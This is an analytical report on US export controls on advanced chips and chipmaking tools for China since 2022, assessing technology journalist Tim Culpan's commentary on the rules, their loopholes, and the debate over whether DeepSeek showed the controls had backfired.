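# Tim Culpan on US semiconductor export controls against China, 2022 onward

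## What did the October 2022 chip controls restrict, and how did Tim Culpan judge them?

Export controls are US rules that forbid companies to sell certain goods, software and know-how abroad without a licence. In October 2022 the United States applied them to China's entire advanced computing industry. The rules cut off sales to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines it would need to make such chips. The Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the controls, justified them on the grounds that China's armed forces use advanced computing. Washington has since tightened some of the rules and loosened others, and people still disagree about whether they hold China back or push it to build its own industry faster.

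Tim Culpan, a technology journalist in Taipei, has commented on the controls since the week they appeared. He was a reporter at Bloomberg from 2006 to 2016 and then a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion until 2024, according to Ghost Island Media, a Taiwanese podcast company that interviewed him in 2026. He had left by 19 September 2024, when TechNode's *Apple becomes first customer of TSMC's Arizona plant* described him as an independent journalist. He then started a newsletter, though he had not planned to, as he wrote in *So, here we are*, a note to readers a month after he announced that he was leaving. He named it Culpium in January 2025, in *Apple Doubles Down with Second Chip at TSMC Arizona*. When he argues about China, he cites his experience, as in Culpium's *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China* (December 2025), where he refers to "my 25 years covering this space".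 He also has something of a stake in the subject, because he is writing a book on Taiwan's technology industry. The book aims to show foreign readers why Taiwan deserves international support and protection, according to his Chinese-language announcement in *Introducing "The World's Smallest Superpower"*.

### Nodes, machines and lists

The chip industry sorts its manufacturing methods into process nodes, named in nanometres. A smaller number means a more advanced chip, with smaller transistors that run faster on less power. Most companies that design chips, including Nvidia, own no factories and send their designs to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies. The largest foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, was offering 5-nanometre chips in October 2022. The established process at China's largest foundry, SMIC in Shanghai, was then 14 nanometres.

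Foundries print circuits onto silicon with light, and the kind of light limits how fine the circuits can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography is the older method, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) is the newer one. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. According to Bloomberg's *China's Top Chipmaker Makes Big Tech Advances Despite US Curbs* (2022), nodes such as 5 and 3 nanometres require these machines, and ASML had not shipped any to mainland China because Washington had pressed the Dutch government to prevent it.

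An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models, which requires doing a very large number of simple calculations at once. Before October 2022, the main American tool for keeping sensitive technology from Chinese buyers was the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that companies may supply only with a licence. An interagency committee adds an organisation when it finds reasonable cause to believe that the organisation's activities are contrary to US security or foreign policy. Under President Trump, the department had put SMIC on the list and stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

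A list of banned buyers is easy to get around. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gave an example in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published that same October. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, which builds supercomputers for the military. The university got the processors through shell companies and used them to build world-leading supercomputers.

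### The rule of 7 October 2022

The new rule therefore applied to a whole country. Its first part dealt with AI chips. By Allen's account, a chip fell under it only if it passed two limits, 300 trillion operations a second and 600 gigabytes a second in exchanging data with other chips. The second limit meant that the rule covered chips designed to work together by the hundred in a data centre, but not a powerful chip that works alone in a games console. Sellers could still apply for a licence, but officials would presume denial, so Allen called the requirement effectively a ban. It also bound foreign manufacturers that relied on American technology or software, since otherwise a foundry in Taiwan could have made the same chips for Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the rule, adds a separate control on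 anything destined for a Chinese supercomputer. It also widens the range of foreign-made goods that 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List could no longer buy without a licence.

The rule restricted only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia was able to design two compliant products for China, the A800 and H800. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials meant to catch both with an update a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) announced that update on 17 October 2023. The update dropped the test of connection speed and restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance limit or a new one on "performance density", essentially computing power relative to chip size.

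The second part dealt with the tools for making chips. The thresholds stand in the announcement of the day, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Suppliers needed a licence to equip any factory in China that made:

- logic chips (processors) at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, if their transistors rise from the silicon instead of lying flat on it;
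- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or below;
- NAND, the memory that keeps data with the power off, with 128 layers or more.

The bureau would presume denial for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for those owned by foreign multinationals. The rules also covered parts for Chinese companies that wanted to build their own chipmaking machines. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of the rest of the world's chipmaking equipment, had not yet joined the controls.

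Under the third part, from 12 October any "US person" needed a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at such factories. Existing law already barred Americans from helping with foreign missiles or nuclear weapons, but generally only if they knew they were doing so. The bureau argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins commercial research to the defence industry, had made this hard to know, and it dropped the condition for the most advanced chips. The rule affected senior staff at Chinese companies. The American Conservative's *Playing for Chips* quotes Bloomberg's finding that six of the seven key research executives at Piotech, a leading Chinese maker of chip equipment, were American citizens.

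The bureau gave the same justification for all three parts. It wrote that China's military was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up its decisions and run autonomous systems, and that the state was using AI to watch its citizens. The bureau did not cite the commercial rivalry between American and Chinese chipmakers, though the rule plainly affects it.

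### "Right Call, Wrong Time"

Culpan's column appeared on 11 October, four days after the announcement. The trade site Data Center Knowledge reprinted it under the headline "Right Call, Wrong Time", but Culpan (2022), in *US Chip Restrictions on China*, is more guarded. He wrote that the new restrictions "may arguably have commercial and geopolitical merit", but he does not mention weapons or surveillance or argue that the controls would make anyone safer. He states outright that the timing "couldn't be worse". Citing the column as an early endorsement of the controls therefore means relying on the headline, and editors usually write headlines.

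Culpan first argued that the rule was no surprise, because Washington had signalled its intentions for months. He saw the measures as a natural continuation of what Trump had started. This view has some merit, since Huawei and SMIC had been under American restrictions for years. But those restrictions were aimed at named companies, and Allen read the October rule as a broader change in policy. In his reading, the older aim of keeping the United States two process nodes ahead of China had given way to pushing Chinese manufacturing back below the level it had already reached.

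Culpan then warned readers not to "overdramatize" the effect on China or on the companies that sell to it. The curbs applied to production at 14 nanometres or less, but most of China's capacity was at 28 nanometres or older, and "with a few exceptions" its chipmakers had failed to get past 14. The curbs would therefore have little effect on factories that already couldn't make the restricted chips.

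Most of the column is about the stock market. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, had fallen more than 9% in two days, and Culpan thought the controls could not explain the drop. He compared Lam Research, an American maker of chipmaking tools, with TSMC. Lam's shares fell 12%, which made sense to him because the company made 31% of its sales in China. TSMC's shares fell 9% in New York, and in Taipei they fell as much as 7.1% on the Tuesday, their steepest intraday fall in 27 years. Yet TSMC earned only 10% of its revenue in China and had already lost Huawei as a customer.

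A rough calculation, which is not Culpan's, assumes that a company's value moves in proportion to its sales. On that assumption, Lam's fall corresponds to losing about two-fifths of its Chinese business (12 divided by 31), which is a gloomy forecast but a possible one for a toolmaker under the new rule. TSMC's fall corresponds to losing nine-tenths of its Chinese business (9 divided by 10), which a rule aimed at top-end AI chips and 28 listed organisations could hardly cause. TSMC also fell by about as much as the index, as one would expect if something was lowering share prices across the industry.

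Culpan suspected that investors were selling chip stocks because of the business cycle. After two years of shortages and inflation, central banks were raising interest rates, and he thought a recession was almost inevitable, which would cut demand for phones and data centres. Parts of the industry already had more chips than they could sell. Equipment makers could not deliver on time, and ASML had to postpone booking some of its revenue. He supposed that investors had not studied the Commerce Department's 139 pages and simply saw one more reason to leave a sector that was already sliding. Washington, he wrote, "just gave it a nudge". He expected TSMC to report little direct damage in its results that Thursday, and thought its spending plans and inventories would be the figures to watch.

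The inference is plausible, but two days of share prices are weak evidence for it. Culpan gives no figures for the sector in the weeks before, or for the rest of the market on the same days. The controls might equally have caused a fall across the whole industry, if investors feared Chinese retaliation or further restrictions. The comparison also understates TSMC's exposure. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, so when Nvidia loses a sale in China, TSMC loses an order from an American customer. Still, the known revenue losses were small compared with the fall in share prices. Lowy Institute's *The chips are down for China* puts the loss in chipmakers' market value at more than US$240 billion in the first week, and Nvidia's expected loss of revenue at US$400 million for the quarter. Other companies also lost business, but the gap is wide enough to make "overreaction" a fair word.

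That December, Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf (2022) disagreed with Culpan in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*. They judged the rules as a strategy to constrain China's technological ambitions and held that the administration had got the timing right. Culpan was judging by the state of the industry, and he never says what Washington would have gained by waiting. Waiting would probably have made the controls less effective. Allen reported that Chinese companies, expecting controls, were already buying equipment far beyond their normal needs, and a delay until the market recovered would have given them longer to do it.

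### What the column leaves out

Culpan's column treats the rule as one about making chips and does not mention its limits on AI chips. His main reason for calm, that Chinese chipmaking was already behind, made those limits worse for Chinese AI companies. If Chinese foundries could not produce advanced processors, these companies had to buy them abroad, and CSIS cites an estimate that Nvidia had 95% of the country's AI chip sales. Culpan also leaves out memory chips. YMTC, a Chinese maker of NAND memory, was good enough for Apple to have considered it as a supplier, and the rule directly covered YMTC's most advanced factories.

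This explains much of the difference between Culpan and the analysts who wrote that month. Allen described a policy of "strangling with an intent to kill". In *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Sheehan (2022) saw an attempt to "fatally undermine" Chinese chip manufacturing. Neither view conflicts with Culpan's figure for capacity, and Allen noted that Chinese production was overwhelmingly at older nodes. Culpan was measuring what Chinese factories would lose in 2022, while Allen and Sheehan were considering what China would be unable to build or buy in later years, which was the point of the rule.

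His "few exceptions" also needed more explanation. In July 2022 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, had examined a processor for mining Bitcoin. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* concluded that SMIC appeared to have made it with 7-nanometre technology, two generations ahead of its established process. Culpan's own employer reported the finding within days. The achievement was limited. The chip measured only 19.3 square millimetres, according to SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* (2022), and TechInsights thought it might be a step towards a true 7-nanometre process that could also produce the denser logic and memory circuits found in more complex processors. Culpan may simply have given the finding little weight. In August he had published a column about the billions lost to over-ambitious plans for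 a leading chip sector, which The Japan Times ran as "China has painted itself into a semiconductor corner".

But the exception was SMIC, China's largest foundry, and it had got there under American restrictions. Since late 2020 US suppliers had needed a licence to sell SMIC equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres or below. The word "uniquely" left an opening for equipment that could also make less advanced chips. SMIC had told analysts in mid-2020, as Bloomberg recalled, that a large share of its 14-nanometre equipment could make more advanced chips too. The October rule closed that opening for new purchases by setting the threshold at 16 and 14 nanometres. But SMIC kept the machines it already owned, and within a year a Huawei phone was on sale with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor.

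## How did restricted chips and tools still reach Chinese firms?

Huawei's Mate 60 Pro went on sale at the end of August 2023 for US$900. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019 and could no longer order chips from TSMC, yet its new phone downloaded data at more than 350 megabits a second, about as fast as an iPhone on a 5G network. Chinese state media celebrated, and politicians in Washington blamed each other for what looked like a failure of the controls.

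Culpan thought both reactions premature. In his 4 September column, carried by the South African site TechCentral, he wrote that the success of the sanctions was "painted in shades of grey" and that their true impact was yet to come. He pointed to two gaps in the controls. Old machines could do more than the rule assumed, and new ones were still arriving from the Netherlands. Two more gaps came to light later, as Chinese companies obtained chips through intermediaries and bought or rented them in third countries.

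### Old machines

Neither Huawei nor SMIC had published the processor's specifications, so Culpan relied on Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, who told him that SMIC had almost certainly made it at 7 nanometres or better. SMIC had no EUV machines and used ASML's DUV machines, whose light is too coarse to print such fine circuits in one exposure. Multi-patterning gets around this limit by splitting a dense pattern into several sparser ones and printing them in turn on the same silicon, each slightly offset from the last. The technique is about 40 years old, and TSMC had used it for its own 7-nanometre chips. Patel said SMIC could reach 7 nanometres by running the lithography step at least four times. Since SMIC had already made a simple Bitcoin chip at 7 nanometres, Culpan called the new processor evolutionary rather than revolutionary.

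Each extra exposure takes up machine time, so a foundry needs more machines for the same output. Culpan acknowledged this but called the added expense "marginal", which looks like an underestimate. Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*, which draws on the Financial Times, puts SMIC's 7-nanometre yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) at less than a third of TSMC's. A foundry that gets a third as many working chips from each wafer pays about three times as much for each one, before counting the extra exposures. Some of that difference probably came from inexperience. But Huawei had no other supplier, and Beijing wanted the chip badly enough that cost may have mattered little. Douglas Fuller, who studies China's chip industry at Copenhagen Business School, said of SMIC's plans for 5 nanometres: "If money is no object,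 then it might happen."

Culpan thought the bigger problem was how the rule was written. American officials had restricted equipment according to the chips it was meant to make. He compared this to a ban on jet engines that can reach 100 knots, which an aircraft maker could get around by fitting four engines instead of one. The comparison fits DUV machines well. Most of the supplies in a chip factory can produce both forbidden and permitted chips, according to a Bloomberg feature that the Taipei Times ran that November, and this made the rule hard for the Commerce Department to apply. The department had also kept granting licences to some of SMIC's suppliers after putting the company on the Entity List. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) reached much the same diagnosis as Culpan and recommended regulating lithography machines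 by what they can produce, whatever the buyer declares.

Culpan thought Chinese chipmakers might reach 5 nanometres with old tools, though many years behind TSMC, Samsung and Intel. He considered it "highly unlikely" that they could use those tools to get beyond 5. Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice president who had championed lithography there, expected SMIC to reach 5 nanometres with the machines it already had.

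SMIC has not quite reached 5 nanometres. TechInsights examined the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones, and reported in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) that SMIC had made it on N+3, an improved version of its 7-nanometre process. The circuits were still significantly larger than those of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre chips. SemiAnalysis took the same processor apart in June 2026 and counted 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, against 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, a late member of TSMC's 7-nanometre family, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*. TSMC introduced N6 in 2020, so by that measure SMIC trails by about five years, the same lag that Culpan gave for 7 nanometres in 2023.

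*SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026), 虎嗅网's Chinese summary of the teardown, also gives an idea of how hard further steps would be. SMIC makes its transistor fins by repeatedly coating and etching a pattern of lines 128 nanometres apart until the spacing is about 32. The finest metal lines need the same treatment, which leaves so little margin that the trench walls visibly lean. SMIC could in theory match TSMC's 5-nanometre density with one more version of the process, about a fifth denser than N+3, but more layers would need this quadruple patterning. A further version with contacts on the back of the wafer might go past 5 nanometres, at very high cost. Culpan's limit is therefore not a physical one, but SMIC has not yet reached it.

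Huawei has meanwhile sought better performance by stacking silicon. The Kirin 9050 Pro, which it introduced with the Mate 90 phones in October 2026, has one piece for computing and one for memory, stacked on top of each other. Li (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, relays the company's claim of 55% more transistors per unit of area at the same process node. That doesn't amount to a new generation, because the two pieces are the same size and Huawei is using twice the silicon on the same footprint. The stacking still seems to help. The research firm Bernstein, quoted in 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), estimates that it cut Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to three. Culpan's forecast about process nodes has held up for three years, but it is becoming a poorer guide to how good the finished chips are.

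### Allies

The United States imposed its controls in October 2022 without the Netherlands or Japan. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that this was a gamble because Dutch and Japanese companies could have taken over the business that American toolmakers lost. In late January 2023 both governments agreed to join, but they still had to write their own rules. Japan planned to start in July, with restrictions similar in scope to the American ones, according to the Taipei Times (2023). The Dutch controls took effect on 1 September, but ASML had licences to ship advanced DUV machines until the end of the year.

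Chinese factories therefore had almost 15 months after the American rule to buy such machines, and they stockpiled them. This was the second gap Culpan described in his column. He noted that ASML did not expect permission to ship more of that equipment from 2024, and he thought the allies had "plenty of ways to tighten up their curbs", such as covering more equipment or adding materials. Around the turn of the year, the Dutch government partly revoked ASML's licence for two advanced models, according to giga.law's *Netherlands Limits ASML's Chip Exports to China After U.S. Restrictions*. In September 2024 it extended its own controls to two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, according to Domino Theory.

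Much of what China bought was legal throughout. Fortune (2023) reported that Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip equipment, earned 43% of its quarterly sales in China, up from 24% a year before, because of demand for less advanced machinery. These legal sales mean that the controls redirected much Chinese spending towards permitted tools, and SMIC had already shown that it could do a lot with such tools.

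Machines need spare parts and maintenance, so Washington also tried to limit servicing of the ones China already had. Fortune (2024) reported in April that the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive equipment they had sold before the controls. *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that by August the Dutch government was planning to let ASML's licences for maintenance and parts on its best DUV machines expire at the end of the year. Culpan does not appear to have written about the servicing dispute.

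ASML was still selling equipment and providing servicing to Chinese customers in 2026, according to *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The commentary also cites a Financial Times report that Chinese factories were upgrading old ASML machines to make 7-nanometre chips. In April John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, warned that ASML planned to start shipping more DUV machines to China as early as that autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026). Fedasiuk and Torres want Washington and its allies to deny all lithography exports to China by default and to restrict servicing of the more capable DUV machines already there.

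Such measures would be expensive for the Netherlands. DUV-related exports to China made up about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to an Economist article in The Nightly, an Australian site, and most of these tools, parts and services fall outside the controls. The same article discusses US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's allegation that an EUV machine may have reached China, for which he has published no evidence. Many experts think it highly unlikely that a whole machine got through, though some believe that components did.

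### Front companies

In 2024 TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip, and found that TSMC had made it with its 7-nanometre process, despite the ban on supplying Huawei. The Information and Reuters then named Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, as the company that had placed the orders. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei. The method resembles the one that got Intel processors to China's military university, in which a restricted buyer gets chips through a company that is not on any restricted list.

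Sophgo is an affiliate of Bitmain, a Beijing company that designs chips for mining Bitcoin. In October 2024, Culpan reported in Culpium's *TSMC Planned to Make Bitmain Chips in the US* that TSMC had planned to make Bitmain's chips at its new Arizona factory, for which the US government had granted it $6.6 billion. His sources said preparations had gone far enough that the masks that carry the circuit patterns had reached Arizona. TSMC then dropped the plan. Culpan understood that TSMC's most senior managers had not known about the plan at first. The company declined to comment.

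He thought the plan was probably legal. Bitmain was not on the Entity List, and although Taiwanese prosecutors had investigated it for allegedly poaching engineers through two front companies, they had deferred prosecution. The Arizona plant would not have given Bitmain better technology, because Bitmain was already buying 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre chips from TSMC in Taiwan. He objected on political grounds. TSMC had been "pretty tone deaf" even to consider the idea, he wrote, because it had sided with the United States and Chinese customers now carried risks that a legal check would miss. He argued that TSMC should work out the smart move for itself, before the Commerce Department sent it a letter.

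In November 2024, within weeks, the Commerce Department sent the letter and ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. The order supports Culpan's judgement of the risk, though the department was responding to the Huawei case, not to Bitmain's mining chips.

Culpan blurred the difference between AI chips and Bitcoin chips when he called them "remarkably similar" because both do massive number-crunching. A designer may well be able to move from one to the other, as Bitmain did, but nobody can train an AI model on a Bitcoin chip because it can do only the calculation that mining requires. Bitmain was risky because of its connection to Sophgo and its ability to design AI chips, but the mining chips it wanted from Arizona would not have helped Huawei.

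He came closer to this distinction in January 2025, when he reported in Culpium's *TSMC to Make Chips for Cryptominer Bitdeer at New US Fab* that TSMC would start making chips in Arizona that quarter for Bitdeer, another mining company. Bitdeer began as a division of Bitmain, and Bitmain's co-founder Wu Jihan runs it. It is registered in Singapore, but Culpan thought it was probably still Chinese, partly because the lawyers who handled its stock market listing mostly worked in their firms' China practices. That is weak evidence, but the many former Bitmain executives among Bitdeer's shareholders make its connection to Bitmain clear enough. The Commerce Department had added Sophgo to the Entity List that same week. Chiang Min-yen, the researcher in Taipei who had traced the links between Bitmain, Sophgo and Huawei, told Culpan that Bitdeer's ties to Bitmain raised "significant red flags",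 but said it was unclear whether Bitdeer had violated any controls.

TSMC neither confirmed nor denied the plan. It replied that it was "a law-abiding company" with a robust system for monitoring its exports, and that it would investigate and inform the Commerce Department if it had reason to suspect a problem. According to Culpan's summary, chief executive C.C. Wei said when the company announced its results that Washington worries most about AI chips, and that TSMC has the expertise to tell them from harmless products. "I believe him," Culpan wrote, but he pointed out that TSMC had still made chips for a Huawei front.

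Culpan gave TSMC the benefit of the doubt "for now". Nobody had found a clear connection between Bitdeer and Huawei, and Wu had left Bitmain partly because he opposed its move into AI. But Culpan asked whether such customers were important enough to justify any risk. That is a reasonable commercial question, but answering it requires figures he did not have, such as what TSMC earned from them. Both articles rely largely on anonymous sources, so his reporting is the only support for the Arizona details.

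The same month, Washington responded more broadly to the Sophgo affair with a rule requiring TSMC and other foundries to look more closely at the companies that design and package the chips they make. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes how the rule was meant to stop AI chips from reaching China under false pretences. It made mandatory some of the caution that Culpan had wanted TSMC to show voluntarily.

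### Third countries

A Chinese company can also buy American chips from a dealer in another country, or rent computing time over the internet on chips that stay abroad. In its final week, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to address this with the AI diffusion rule, which limited AI chip exports by country. The first of its three tiers was the United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, which could buy chips with few restrictions. Most other countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, were in the second tier, which capped the computing power they could import. The third tier kept an effective ban on exports to China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes.

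Critics objected that the caps punished friendly countries and would drive them to other suppliers. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published a commentary arguing that the rule would significantly undermine American leadership in AI. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply. When press reports in 2026 suggested that a similar rule was coming, the Commerce Department called the old one "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", Tom's Hardware reported. Culpan has made no known statement on the rule, and his Bitdeer article, published within days of it, does not discuss it.

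The nearest thing to a replacement for the diffusion rule came in November 2026. Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, describes it as a restriction on China's remote access to advanced computing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, adds that the new controls require licences for five countries with a high risk of diversion, most of them in Southeast Asia, and make it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries. They are much narrower than the diffusion rule, which covered the whole world to catch resellers in a few places.

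Enforcement has been slow. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium cites press reports that the department had earlier paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security.

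Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement could double the American lead in installed computing power in 2027, from six times what Chinese firms can use to twelve times. The estimate assumes that Washington would stop smuggling, police remote access and withdraw the licences it has granted for Nvidia's H200 chip, so it does not isolate the effect of smuggling.

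## Does DeepSeek show that the controls backfired on AI?

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Ball (2025) writes in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* that it was the first model to publicly match o1, OpenAI's best model of that kind. DeepSeek said it had trained V3, the model R1 is built on, with about 2,000 chips for less than $6 million. Meta used more than 16,000 chips for its latest system, according to *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (Sheehan and Winter-Levy, 2025). Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January.

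Many people concluded that the controls had backfired. At its strongest, the argument is that Chinese engineers who couldn't buy the best chips had to do more with fewer, and so found methods that American companies, with plenty of chips, had little reason to look for. On this view, the engineers will keep those methods when better chips arrive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still arguing along these lines in April 2026, when he said of China's researchers that "because they're limited in compute, they also come up with extremely smart algorithms" (quoted in Smith 2026, *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*). Huang wants to sell chips to China, but people without that interest have made the causal claim too. Sheehan thought DeepSeek's efficiency was "likely a knock-on effect" of the controls, though he did not say that they had backfired.

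The controls backfired on AI only if Chinese AI is better off today than it would have been had its developers been free to buy Nvidia's best chips all along. Clever engineering under pressure isn't enough to show that the controls backfired.

### Culpan's answer

Culpan waited for the initial reaction to subside before replying on 3 February in Culpium's *Deepseek is More Wall Street Than Silicon Valley*. He called the backfire argument "asinine" and a good example of confirmation bias. He thought DeepSeek's parent company explained more than its nationality did. DeepSeek began as a side project of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades on patterns its computers find in large amounts of data. Computing costs reduce such a fund's profits, so its staff learn to look for savings, and Culpan thought DeepSeek had inherited the habit.

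Kevin Xu, a technology investor interviewed in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, supports him on this. Xu said the team had run its own data centre, as trading funds usually do, probably since 2019, and had learned there how to fit software closely to hardware. If so, some of DeepSeek's skill is older than the controls. Xu also warned against drawing wider conclusions about China from such an unusual company.

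Culpan's account of the technology is less convincing. He wrote that DeepSeek's breakthrough was to discard unnecessary data, but the company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Much of the saving came from the model's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, but it divides most of them among specialised "experts" and uses only 37 billion for each token. It also does most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones.

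His main example was multi-head latent attention, a way to save memory. When a language model writes, it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, it stores two sets of numbers for every earlier token, which take up a lot of memory in a long conversation. DeepSeek's method compresses both sets into one much shorter list and stores only that. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company's engineers, reports that this takes about 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, that is about 7 gigabytes instead of 52.

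DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese technology site 36Kr that the method began when one of his young researchers, who had been summarising existing designs, "suddenly came up with an idea" for an alternative. A team then spent several months getting it to work. Culpan took this as evidence that the chip controls had not driven the invention. The 2022 rule supports his view, because it limited the speed of chips and of the links between them, but not their memory. Still, a company that can serve more users with each chip benefits most when it can't buy more chips. Liang's account explains where the idea came from, but not why DeepSeek thought it was worth months of a team's time.

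Culpan also quoted Liang as saying that DeepSeek's problem "has never been money, but the ban on high-end chips". That is good evidence that the controls hurt the company, but the shortage of chips may also have made its engineers more inventive.

### Slower links and legal chips

The restrictions did shape some of DeepSeek's engineering. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips Nvidia designed to comply with the October 2022 rule. An H800 exchanges data with the other chips in its server at 400 gigabytes a second, down from 900 in the unrestricted version. Zhao and colleagues attribute the cut to "regulatory compliance" and describe design choices they made to work with the slower links. For example, DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism, which splits a single calculation across several chips and therefore depends on fast links.

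Other parts of DeepSeek's work dealt with a bottleneck that the rule had not created. V3's experts sit on different servers, and the network between servers carries only 50 gigabytes a second. Left alone, the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek therefore sent each token to experts on at most four servers, and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit. Culpan was right that the controls didn't inspire the whole design, but he went too far in saying that this explanation "misses the mark".

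He also argued that if scarcity breeds efficiency, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which faced the same curbs, should have become efficient before DeepSeek did. This shows that scarcity was not enough by itself, but scarcity may still have mattered, because rich companies with large stocks of chips would have felt it later.

Large companies have since released efficient models too. In April 2025 Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters at a time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a speculative 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5. ChinaTechNews reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) that by July 2026 analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence were describing a leaner approach as typical of Chinese firms. A hedge fund's culture can't directly explain Alibaba's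 efficiency. Alibaba may have been short of chips itself or learned from DeepSeek, which publishes its methods, but the evidence doesn't show which.

American companies have also built efficient models, without any controls to push them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, took about as much computation to train as Alibaba's model and scores about the same on Epoch AI's index. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a US government study from 2026, compares the cost of running that model with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. If the controls gave Chinese developers an advantage in efficiency, it is not a large one.

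The case is also a poor test of the controls because H800s were legal when Nvidia sold them. In a guest post for ChinaTalk, the AI policy researchers Heim and Huang wrote that H800s performed much like the H100s available in the United States for DeepSeek's purposes. They considered the October 2023 update the first real restriction on AI chips. Because DeepSeek had good chips, R1 could hardly prove that a ban on them had failed, and it is weak evidence that going without them makes engineers more inventive. Heim and Huang add that DeepSeek had run Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s, an earlier Nvidia chip, and reportedly had 50,000 H800s. They suspect that DeepSeek needed many chips for the trial and error that taught it to use chips more efficiently.

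Their other point, which weakens the backfire argument most, is that a more efficient method lets a poorer company reach a given level of performance but also lets a richer one build a better model with the chips it already has. DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers could use them on far larger clusters.

### What $6 million covers

DeepSeek's cost figure of $5.576 million made the backfire argument sound stronger than it was. Disconnect's *DeepSeek shows the US failure to contain Chinese tech*, a newsletter article from that January, compared it with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepSeek calculated its figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of H800 time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Its technical report states that this excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes spending on chip purchases, the data centre and staff. It covers only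 V3, and DeepSeek had not disclosed the cost of the further training that produced R1.

Culpan wrote that the true cost was "a lot more", and that anyone who repeated the number without a word like "claimed" deserved to be ignored. He gave no estimate. His complaint applies more to the press coverage than to DeepSeek, which had said what it was counting. The figure is plausible as the price of one training run, and it fits the earlier trend in training costs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about six times as much computation as V3, but GPT-4 was 21 months older, and developers had kept finding cheaper ways to train models in that time.

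### Has the chip shortage slowed Chinese AI?

In January 2025, Winter-Levy distinguished two hopes for the controls. The more optimistic one was that they would prevent China from training any highly capable model, and he accepted that DeepSeek had cast doubt on it. The more realistic one was that they would slow China's development of AI and its spread through the country's economy and armed forces. One good model is little evidence of whether the controls have done that.

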